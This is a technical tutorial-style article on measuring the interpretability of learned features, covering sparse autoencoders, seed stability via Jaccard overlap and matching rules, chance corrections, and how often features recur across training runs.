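# Measuring the interpretability of learned features: stability across seeds, correlation with actions, and agreement with human labels

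## What a learned feature is and what the three scores claim about it

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Much of it concerns features, internal quantities whose values change with the input and to which researchers attach meanings such as "a key is visible" or "this text is in Arabic". Each meaning starts as a guess, and researchers use several scores to test it. Seed stability measures whether a similar feature appears again when training starts over from different random numbers. Correlation with actions measures whether the feature varies with an agent's choices. Label agreement measures whether different people give the feature the same meaning.

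### Policies, activations and neurons

An agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an action. Its policy is the function that turns a state $s$ into a probability for each available action $a$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. When the policy is a neural network, its last layer usually produces one raw score per action, the logit $\ell_a$, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

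$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Logits of 2 for "up", 1 for "right" and 0 for both "down" and "left" give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

The network computes the logits from the state through layers of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, so a layer of $d$ neurons yields a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $d$ activations for each state. Training adjusts the weights from random starting values. The seed is the number that fixes those values and the other random choices, and a run is one complete training with one seed.

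The word "feature" has no settled definition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the field's most significant open questions. For the three scores, it is enough to define a feature as a scalar computed inside the network for every input, such as a single neuron's activation.

### Why single neurons often mix meanings

Individual neurons are often hard to name because many of them respond to more than one kind of thing. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

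The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more quantities than it has neurons by giving each quantity its own direction, a pattern of activation across neurons, provided that only a few quantities are present at any time. Suppose a layer has two neurons. "Key visible" adds the pattern (1, 0) to its activations, "door ahead" adds (0, 1) and "dead end" adds (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is then active for both keys and dead ends, which are unrelated, and someone reading only that neuron couldn't tell which is present. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) give the same account of robot policies in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. In these policies, a quantity such as the coming gripper action is spread over several neurons, and each neuron carries parts of many quantities.

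Besides a shortage of neurons, minimising the training loss can give a neuron a mixed meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own symbol. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts A's symbol perfectly and otherwise spreads its prediction evenly over the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two symbols, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with the mixed meaning.

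Some networks represent interpretable quantities more cleanly than this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found its interpretable quantities in single channels, each in effect one neuron repeated over the squares of the board. The channels represented these quantities at least as cleanly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a more elaborate method.

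### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to pull mixed quantities apart. It has two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

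Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one SAE feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity, so that most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ end up at exactly zero. (The decoder vectors need a fixed length. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the vectors.)

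Suppose the activations of the two-neuron layer are (1.4, 1.4). An SAE with the three decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) can rebuild this exactly as 1.4 of "key visible" plus 1.4 of "door ahead", at a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 of "dead end" alone, at a penalty of 2λ. The penalty therefore favors the second code, which has only one active feature. That code is also the right one if the network represents dead ends with the direction (0.7, 0.7).

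Other SAEs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on a 512-neuron layer of an agent that plays Ms. Pacman. The SAE had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active on any frame. One feature was active on about 1% of frames, consistently when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent favour continuing left or turning up over turning back.

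Neither term of the training objective refers to human concepts, to the agent's actions or to what another run would learn. An SAE can therefore score well on both terms and still produce features that nobody can name, that are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, or that don't reappear in another run. Some objectives do include a term about actions. For example, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must work out a hidden sorting rule by trial and error, and adds a third term that rewards the SAE for predicting the agent's logits from $\mathbf{z}$. Part of any link between these features and the agent's actions therefore comes from the training objective.

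### How a feature gets its name, and why the name is weak evidence

To name a feature, researchers first fix a probe set, a collection of inputs on which they record every feature's activation. A feature's top-activating set is the $k$ probe inputs on which it is most active. A person, or now often a language model, reads this set and writes down what its members have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls this bottom-up interpretation, whereas top-down methods start with a concept and search for features that correspond to it. Researchers choose $k$ at their discretion. Tan and colleagues profiled each feature from the 64 decisions on which it was most active, and other researchers read ten examples.

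The names this produces are often convincing, but they may fit only the text they came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons from BERT, an early language model, using the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in each of four collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based collection reported historical events with their dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. A reader who saw only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning and had no reason to doubt it.

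They also ran a null control, repeating the procedure on random directions, where no real relation need exist. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. Inputs at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another, so a shared pattern is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

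Reading only the strongest examples also makes a feature look more specific than it is. For a feature that Bricken and colleagues labelled "Arabic script", 98% of the text fragments with high activations were Arabic, compared with 81% of all the fragments on which it was active and 25% of those with the weakest activations. A top-activating set leaves out the inputs on which the feature stays at zero, so a feature that activates on some keys but not others can still have a top-activating set full of keys. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses the term sensitivity for how reliably a feature activates on inputs that resemble its known examples.

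A name can also be too general or too specific. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that an earlier method had described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the description was plausible for every example the earlier method had used. Sharkey and colleagues add that readers of such examples may project their own concepts onto a network that works with quite different ones. They recommend treating every description as a hypothesis until it has made good predictions.

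### The maze agent

Mazes suit this kind of testing because people can quickly see what is happening in them, one of the advantages that *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) mentions. Suppose an agent walks through small mazes that contain keys, and can move up, down, left or right. Brown and Young (2026) trained agents with the same four moves on eight-by-eight mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Keys also appear in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). In their "Keys and Chests" game, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns its reward only from the chests. Where the agent should go next in a game like that depends partly on whether a key is in view.

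Researchers train this agent in several runs that differ only in their seed, and for each run they train an SAE with 512 features on one layer of that agent. They record 100 episodes of 100 steps once and present the resulting 10,000 states, the probe set, to every run's agent. Each run then yields a table of feature activations with 10,000 rows and 512 columns, and a table of the probabilities of the four actions in the same states.

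The runs can be compared because they share a probe set. Two agents with different starting weights end up with different internal coordinates, so neuron 12 of one has no particular relation to neuron 12 of the other, and comparing their decoder vectors number by number would be meaningless. Researchers can instead compare which states activate a feature. But consecutive states differ by a single move, so the 10,000 states provide far fewer than 10,000 independent pieces of evidence, and a top-activating set may come largely from one episode. In the robot study by Ahmed and colleagues, a feature's name holds only if its activity on new recordings is spread over several episodes, with no single episode supplying too much of it.

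In the first run, every picture in one feature's top-activating set shows a key. A researcher labels the feature "key visible". So far, the only evidence for this label is those pictures.

### Three claims about one label

Bricken and colleagues already split the case for a feature into separate claims. For each feature, they checked, among other things, what activates it, how it affects the output and whether a second model trained with another seed also has it. The three scores divide the case in a similar way.

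Seed stability tests whether the feature is just an accident of one run. If agents with other starting weights also develop a feature that is active on much the same states, something in the mazes or the task makes agents likely to learn it. One way to measure this similarity is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of states that two top-activating sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

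Correlation with actions is meant to show that a feature is related to behaviour, so the probability of "left" or "up" should tend to rise or fall as the feature's activation rises. A feature can be related to behaviour even if the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, make this point about robots, where seeing a feature become active alongside an event does not establish that it causes anything. Researchers have to intervene to find that out, for instance by ablation, which sets the feature to zero while the agent acts.

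Label agreement tests the claim that different people interpret a feature the same way, so that a label such as "key visible" is not just one researcher's interpretation. Several annotators independently name, rate or sort the feature, and a statistic such as kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The score depends on the annotators as well as the network, and annotators who all see the same twenty pictures can all make the same mistake.

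None of these claims implies another. A feature that tracks a texture in the drawing of the walls could reappear in every run, because all the agents receive the same kind of picture, even if no action varies with it and no two annotators describe it alike. A feature that mixes "key on the left" with "dead end on the right" could closely follow the probability of "left" in one run, even if no other run contains that mixture and annotators cannot agree on a name for it. And annotators could all label a feature "key visible" even if it exists in only one run and is unrelated to the agent's moves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, point out that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible, and the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducibility.

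### No standard version

Studies use different subsets of these scores and compute them in different ways, even for stability alone. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the underlying network fixed, retrain only the SAE, and measure the share of other runs that contain a decoder vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Bricken and colleagues retrain the language model itself and look for the feature whose activations correlate best with the original's. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should make consistency across runs a priority and proposes a mean correlation for pairs of whole dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether matched features have the same effect on the output. Jin and colleagues use repeated seeds to check the quality of the SAE as a whole.

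The other two scores vary just as much between papers. DuPlessie judged the Ms. Pacman features by personally inspecting the frames and the effect on the chosen action, whereas Tan and colleagues compared activations with concepts taken from the game record, such as the shape the agent had picked. A stability of 0.7 may be a share of runs in one paper and an average correlation in another, so readers cannot compare the two figures until they know what each one measures.

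## Overlap of top-activating inputs between training runs

"Seed stability" can refer to either of two experiments. An SAE-seed experiment retrains only the SAE, with a new seed, on the same frozen network. A policy-seed experiment retrains the agent from new starting weights and then fits a new SAE to it. A feature can be stable in one experiment but not in the other.

### Retraining the SAE and retraining the agent

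An SAE-seed experiment tests whether a feature depends on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs on one layer of a small language model. All nine saw the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also kept the order constant, and they suspect that this makes features easier to match between runs.

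*Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies the method to two robot policies, with five SAE seeds for each. It shows five features whose activity over one recording looks similar across seeds, and concludes that they reflect structure in the policies rather than accidents of the SAE. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because these five features are the most consistent ones, and they could look just as similar if most of the dictionary changed with every seed. All the SAEs for a policy are also trained on the same network's activations, so a feature that the network learned by accident could appear in every one of them.

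The stability claim for the label "key visible" was that something in the mazes makes agents likely to learn such a feature. Only a policy-seed experiment tests this, but it rules out cosine similarity, the easiest way to compare features. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers can use it in an SAE-seed experiment because all decoder vectors lie in the same activation space, but it means little between two agents, whose internal coordinates differ. If neurons 1 and 2 swap places, the direction for "key visible" changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0 although the feature is identical.

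Comparing the inputs that activate each feature avoids this problem, and it can help even within a single network. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs whose decoder vectors can each use only a few neurons. Such a vector can't point in quite the same direction as one from an ordinary SAE, even if both features are active on the same inputs, so Mendoza-Smith compared the inputs.

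### From recorded states to an overlap score

Researchers first choose a common probe set, a single set of states on which they record every agent's features. They need one because trained agents visit different states. For example, one may follow the left wall while another crosses the middle. If researchers recorded each agent's features on its own episodes, the lists of top states would hardly overlap, and a difference in behaviour would look like a difference in features.

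Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, faced this problem with eight retrained policies on each of two simple control tasks. Liu compared rules of the form "in this kind of state, take this action" and defined the kinds of state using states generated by a random policy, before any rules existed. When each agent had its own definitions, the same label could stand for different regions of the state space. A random policy is neutral, but in a maze it may seldom get far enough to reach the interesting situations. An alternative is to take 20 episodes from each of five trained agents, which gives the 100 episodes of the maze example without favoring any one agent.

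Every agent then processes all 10,000 states without acting on them, and researchers list each feature's top-activating set. With $k = 100$, each set contains the top 1% of the probe states.

The Jaccard overlap of two such sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If both sets have $k$ members and share $s$ of them, the Jaccard index is $J = s / (2k - s)$. For example, if "key visible" in run 1 and some feature in run 2 share 40 of their top 100 states, the two sets together contain 160 different states, so $J = 40/160 = 0.25$.

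A $J$ of 0.25 means that two runs share 40% of their states, though it is easily misread as a quarter. The shared fraction is $2J/(1+J)$, so $J$ isn't linear in it. With 50 of 100 states shared, $J$ is 0.33; with about 67 it is 0.5, and with 90 it is 0.82. As a result, mean $J$ can differ even when the average number of shared states is the same. If one pair of runs shares 80 states and another shares none, the mean is 0.33, but if both pairs share 40, it is 0.25.

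### Finding the partner

Computing $J$ for "key visible" requires knowing which feature of run 2 to compare it with. An SAE's features have no inherent order, and Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling them rearranges the weights but leaves the features the same. Researchers therefore calculate the overlap for every pair of features across the two runs, here 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, and apply a matching rule to the resulting table. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) builds such a table for single neurons, using all the samples on which each neuron is active, and suggests hashing methods to approximate $J$ when the table gets too large.

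The matching rule can change the result. Here is a table for two features from each run, with the number of shared states and $J$ in brackets:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 60 (0.43) | 50 (0.33) |
| Feature A2 | 55 (0.38) | 5 (0.03) |

The best-match rule pairs each feature of run A with the feature of run B that overlaps it most. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, for a mean overlap of 0.40. Matching from run B to run A pairs both of run B's features with A1, and the mean is 0.38, so the score depends on the direction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which lets several features share one partner, measures every pair of SAEs in both directions and averages the two results.

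One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the assignment with the highest total overlap, which here pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a mean of 0.36. A1 overlaps more with B1, but pairing them would leave A2 with B2, and those two have almost no overlap. A third rule, which *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) uses to match units of different image models, keeps only pairs in which each is the other's best match. Here it keeps A1 with B1 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

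*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared the first two rules on four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most units, both rules picked the same partner. Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest the networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Paulo and Belrose found little difference between the rules for their SAEs and preferred one-to-one matching on principle.

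Best match is the more natural choice for checking a single label, such as whether run 2 contains anything like "key visible". One-to-one matching has an advantage for comparing whole dictionaries, because it prevents a single broad feature in run 2 from matching twenty features in run 1.

The last step is to average over pairs of runs. Five runs give 10 pairs, or 20 comparisons if each pair is compared in both directions. Researchers may average over one feature's partners or over the whole dictionary, and this choice can greatly affect the result. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 shared 46.5% of its dictionary across seeds but only 5.8% of its 50 top-ranked features.

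### What chance alone produces

Two unrelated features will share some top states by luck. If both sets have $k$ members out of $N$ states, they share $k^2/N$ on average, which for the maze is $100^2/10{,}000 = 1$ state. The corresponding overlap is about

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2N - k} = \frac{100}{19{,}900} \approx 0.005$$

That is negligible, but it grows with $k$. At $k = 5{,}000$, which is half the probe set, two random sets share 2,500 states on average, and $J$ is about one third.

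Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction. Subtract the overlap expected by chance, then divide by the largest value the difference could take:

$$I = \frac{s - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N} = \frac{sN - k^2}{k(N - k)}$$

Identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0 for any $k$. In a test with ten random orderings, Kuncheva found that the uncorrected Jaccard score rose steadily with set size, while the corrected index stayed near zero. For the 40 shared states in the maze, $I = 39/99 \approx 0.39$. The index equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of ones and zeros marking which states are in each set, so it is easier than $J$ to compare with the correlations other studies report.

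Kuncheva's formula assumes that the two sets were chosen independently, but matching selects the candidate with the most overlap out of 512. The number of states shared with one random candidate roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the chance of sharing five or more is about 0.4%. About two of the 512 candidates will do so. The best match for a feature with no real counterpart therefore shares around 5 states, which gives a $J$ of about 0.026. Using 5 instead of 1 as the chance overlap in Kuncheva's formula gives $(40 - 5)/(100 - 5) \approx 0.37$.

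The chance level can be much higher when sets are large relative to the collection they come from. Liu reports a Jaccard overlap of 0.56 between the rule sets from different seeds. But on the pole-balancing task, one rule set covered about 60% of the 193 kinds of state that occurred. Two sets of that size, drawn at random and agreeing on every action, would have a $J$ of about 0.43. Liu also found that the policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of fresh states, no better than chance, and concluded that overlapping descriptions are not evidence of similar behaviour.

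Overlap can also exceed chance because the networks produce similar outputs. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared image networks trained from different seeds and sometimes found high similarity in layers close to the output. It attributes this to accurate networks giving much the same answers, which means their last layers must be similar. Well-trained maze agents may also mostly choose the same moves, so overlap in the layer just before the logits is weaker evidence of a common concept than overlap in earlier layers.

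The score needs a realistic ceiling as well as a floor. A policy-seed experiment changes both the agent and the SAE, so some of the mismatch comes from the SAE alone. Researchers can measure that part by training a second SAE on the same agent. If two SAEs for one agent have a mean overlap of 0.30 and SAEs for different agents have 0.25, retraining the agent accounts for little of the mismatch. Mendoza-Smith used SAE seeds as a baseline in this way. In an ordinary SAE, 68% of features had no partner with a $J$ of at least 0.1 in a second SAE that differed only in its seed. One of the restricted SAEs also left 68% unmatched, so by this measure it differed from an ordinary SAE no more than an SAE with a new seed did.

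### Earlier uses of the score

Researchers measured this kind of overlap long before SAEs. In feature selection, where a "feature" is an input variable such as the activity of a gene, they worry that an algorithm will pick different variables whenever the data change slightly. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) trace the systematic study of this problem to a 2005 paper by Kalousis and colleagues, who used the Jaccard index. Nogueira and colleagues count at least 15 competing measures by 2018 and warn that having so many tempts researchers to report whichever one makes their own method look most stable.

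Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, applied the score to explanations of neural networks. They trained text classifiers ten times, changing only the seed. The classifiers used attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the decision. For every test text, they took the 20% of words with the most attention in each run and calculated the Jaccard distance, $1 - J$, between runs. In one example, two models made the same correct prediction with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Two other methods of ranking words showed similar instability. Averaging a model's parameters during training reduced the instability.

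They summarise the result by saying that 40–60% of the most important units differ between seeds. If these figures are Jaccard distances, the lists had more in common than the wording suggests, since two lists of equal length at a distance of 50% share two thirds of their words. The $J$ expected by chance also differed from that in the maze, and is about 0.11 for two random choices of 20% of the words. Texts in one collection averaged 19 words, so the top 20% came to about four words, and $J$ for two sets of four can only be 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 or 1.

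The 2019 study had no matching problem because both models received the same text and each had one weight per word. It compared which parts of an input mattered for one decision, whereas the maze agents' top-activating sets show which inputs most strongly activate one internal quantity.

### The choice of k, ties and rare features

Even a perfect "key visible" feature can score badly if $k$ is too small. Suppose a key is visible in 2,000 of the 10,000 states, and a feature in each of two runs is strongly active in exactly those states. Among these states, each feature's activation varies slightly for reasons that are unrelated to keys and differ between runs. The two top-100 sets are then roughly random draws from the same 2,000 states, so they share about 5 states, which is as many as the best match among 512 unrelated features would share by chance. At $k = 2{,}000$, both sets would contain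 exactly the key states, and $J$ would be 1.

No single value of $k$ suits both a feature that is active in 2,000 states and one that is active in 50. A study can report the chance-corrected overlap for several values, such as 50, 100, 500 and 2,000, or it can drop $k$ and compare all the states on which each feature is active, as Mendoza-Smith did with text. The sets then have different sizes, which limits $J$. If one feature is active in 100 states and the other in those same 100 plus 300 more, $J$ is $100/400 = 0.25$. Two top-100 sets with 40 states in common have the same $J$, although neither contains the other. Reporting the share of each set that lies inside the other distinguishes the two cases, since the shares are 100% and 25% when one feature is a broader version of the other, and 40% each for the top-100 sets. Nogueira and colleagues extended Kuncheva's index to sets of unequal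 size.

Rare features cause a different error. SAE features are zero on most inputs, so if a feature is active in only 30 states, the other 70 places in its top-100 set go to states with zero activation. Software that breaks these ties by file position picks roughly the first 70 inactive states for every such feature. Two such features that are never active together then share about 70 states and score $70/130 \approx 0.54$, more than twice the score of the pair in the maze example.

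*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) documented the same mistake in the comparison of search engines. When a program sorts documents with equal scores by identification number, they appear in the same order in both rankings, and the measured similarity is too high. Breaking ties at random removes this bias but adds noise. For the top-activating sets, the simplest solution is to include only states with a positive activation and require a minimum number of them for each feature. Lim and colleagues, for instance, excluded features that were active on fewer than 100 of 1.31 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The report should then state how many features fell below the minimum, because the average covers only the remaining features.

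Rarely active features also get lower overlap scores when ties don't affect the scores. Mendoza-Smith compared features with random sets of the same size, a null control that reveals this effect. In two of the SAEs, 97% and 100% of the random sets had no partner above the threshold, compared with 85% and 60% of the real features. The real features overlapped more than chance, but the number of unmatched features partly reflects how rarely they are active.

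### Keeping the order and the weaker activations

The Jaccard overlap ignores the order of states within each top-100 list. If two features share 40 of their top 100 states, $J$ is 0.25 whether the shared states hold places 1 to 40 in both lists, in the same order, or places 61 to 100 in both.

Rank-biased overlap distinguishes them. It looks at the top state alone, then the top two, the top three and so on, calculates at each depth $d$ the fraction $A_d$ of states that the lists share, and adds up the results with weights that shrink as the lists get longer:

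$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

The number $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fall with depth. At $p = 0.9$ the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight, and at $p = 0.98$ the first hundred carry 87%. With $p = 0.98$ and only the first 100 places counted, the pair that agrees at the top scores about 0.76 and the pair that agrees at the bottom scores about 0.04. Corsi and Urbano give versions that handle ties, one of which averages over all possible orders of the tied items. The choice of $p$ is as arbitrary as the choice of $k$, though, and the order near the top may be noise, as it was for the 2,000 key states.

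Correlation over the whole probe set needs neither $k$ nor $p$. Researchers correlate a feature's activations on all 10,000 states in run 1 with those of each candidate in run 2. Li and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and a feature in one network may well have values ten times as large as its counterpart's. They also tried mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relations, and got much the same matches.

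Lim and colleagues matched features by their decoder vectors, then checked the matches by correlating the features' activity across the text. At two of their three sparsity settings, matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match reached 0.03 at most. Features that matched in direction therefore usually matched in activity too. As a null control, they rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its own vectors but destroys any relation to the other dictionary. No pair passed their threshold after the rotation.

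Correlation has its own bias, since a few very large activations can dominate it. Reporting it with the top-$k$ overlap $J$ is informative when the two measures disagree. High correlation with low $J$ suggests a feature like the perfect key detector, which is active in the same places in both runs but with an arbitrary order at the top. High $J$ with low correlation suggests that the features share their strongest examples but differ elsewhere.

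### Neighbouring frames

All the chance levels so far assume that the 10,000 states are independent, but consecutive states are not. A feature active in one state is usually active in the next, so top-activating sets consist of stretches of consecutive states.

Suppose for simplicity that features switch on and off in fixed blocks of ten states, so a top-100 set consists of 10 blocks out of 1,000. Two unrelated features still share one state on average, so Kuncheva's correction stays the same. But they can now share only whole blocks, and the best match among 512 unrelated candidates typically shares two. That is 20 states, or a $J$ of 0.11, four times the earlier figure for the best chance match. The 40 shared states in the maze example still exceed this level, but an overlap of 20 no longer does, although it was well above the earlier chance level of 5.

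The null control should shuffle whole episodes. Shuffling single states would break up the stretches of consecutive states in which a feature stays active, and so understate the overlap that arises by chance. Researchers leave run 1 as it is and randomly reassign the 100 episodes of run 2, using the same reassignment for all 512 features, so that run 1's activations in episode 58 might be compared with run 2's in episode 3. They then repeat the entire search for the best match and record its score. A thousand repetitions give the distribution of best-match scores for unrelated runs. Because the shuffle preserves each state's position within its episode, the null scores include any shared tendency of features to be active in the first few steps. That is usually desirable, unless the feature is supposed to detect the start of an episode.

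It also helps to limit each top-activating set to, for example, two states per episode, so that one long stretch of looking at a key doesn't fill the list. Liu's estimate of how often policies agreed on actions balanced the contributions of the episodes, and its interval accounted for the dependence between states from the same episode.

### Pairs of runs that are not independent

Five runs produce 10 pairs, but the 10 overlap scores are not independent because each run appears in four of them. Suppose four of the agents have a clear "key visible" feature with an overlap of 0.5 in every pair, and the fifth agent lacks it. Six pairs then score 0.5 and four score about 0, for a mean of 0.3. Someone who sees only the 10 scores might report a moderately stable but noisy feature, when a single agent causes all the variation.

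Leaving out one run at a time shows this. Without the fifth agent the mean rises to 0.5, and without any of the others it falls to 0.25. Researchers can get a confidence interval by estimating the uncertainty from the runs rather than the pairs. Nogueira and colleagues derived such an interval for their extension of Kuncheva's index, with one term per run. In the maze, the probe states correspond to their "features", and each run contributes one set. The formula assumes a large number of runs, so with five the interval is only rough. It also treats the sets as given, so it doesn't account for a matching rule that selected each set because it resembled the one from run 1.

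Training more SAEs on the same agents doesn't add independent evidence about whether agents tend to learn the feature. Four SAEs for each of five agents would give 20 dictionaries and 190 pairs, 160 of which compare different agents, but the sample would still be only five independent agents.

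## How many features recur across seeds, and whether recurrence signals meaning

Most published figures on seed stability come from experiments that train SAEs with different seeds on the same language model, so they don't show whether a retrained network would develop the same features. Researchers usually calculate these figures by comparing the SAEs' decoder vectors.

### Measures based on decoder vectors

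A feature usually counts as recurring if another run contains a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with its own is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Chance would not produce a match this close, because almost any two directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and among 16,384 random directions in a space of that size, the best match for a given vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Two vectors that match at 0.7 are still far from identical, since only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

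Researchers build several scores on this comparison. Paulo and Belrose also use the encoder vector, the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines when a feature activates. They match the features of two dictionaries one-to-one by decoder vector and then by encoder vector. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

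Gerasimov and colleagues train many SAEs and give each feature its own score, the reappearance rate. For feature $i$ of one run, with decoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, and $N$ other runs with decoder vectors $\mathbf{e}_j^{(r)}$, it is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j^{(r)}) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $r$ contains a match and 0 otherwise. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Lim and colleagues use the same cosine threshold with only two other runs, and call a feature stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither.

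A fourth measure has no threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of the 2025 *Position* paper, call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ features with decoder vectors $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)|$$

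where $M$ runs over all one-to-one matchings. Despite the name, the quantity it averages is a cosine between weights, not a correlation between activations.

Two pairs of dictionaries can have the same average similarity but share different fractions of their features. Suppose every feature in one pair has a partner at 0.80, while in another pair 80% have one at 0.95 and the other 20% have one at 0.20. Both pairs have a PW-MCC of 0.80, but with a threshold of 0.7, the first shares all its features and the second shares 80%.

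### The counts

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and found that 42% of the features were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times as large, 30% were shared. The cosine similarities between paired features formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of what they call orphans, features almost unrelated to their assigned partners.

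Training more SAEs produced matches for some of these orphans, but slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that part of each dictionary would remain unique however many SAEs were trained.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more recurrence in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on its seventh layer, each with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at once, and compared features with those from the other 95 runs. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features had a rate near that mean. Many were stable, recurring in almost every run, and a smaller group were unstable, recurring in almost none. In one of their tables, 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable. The figures are 45% and 8% in another table for what looks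 like the same setup, so they are uncertain by several points.

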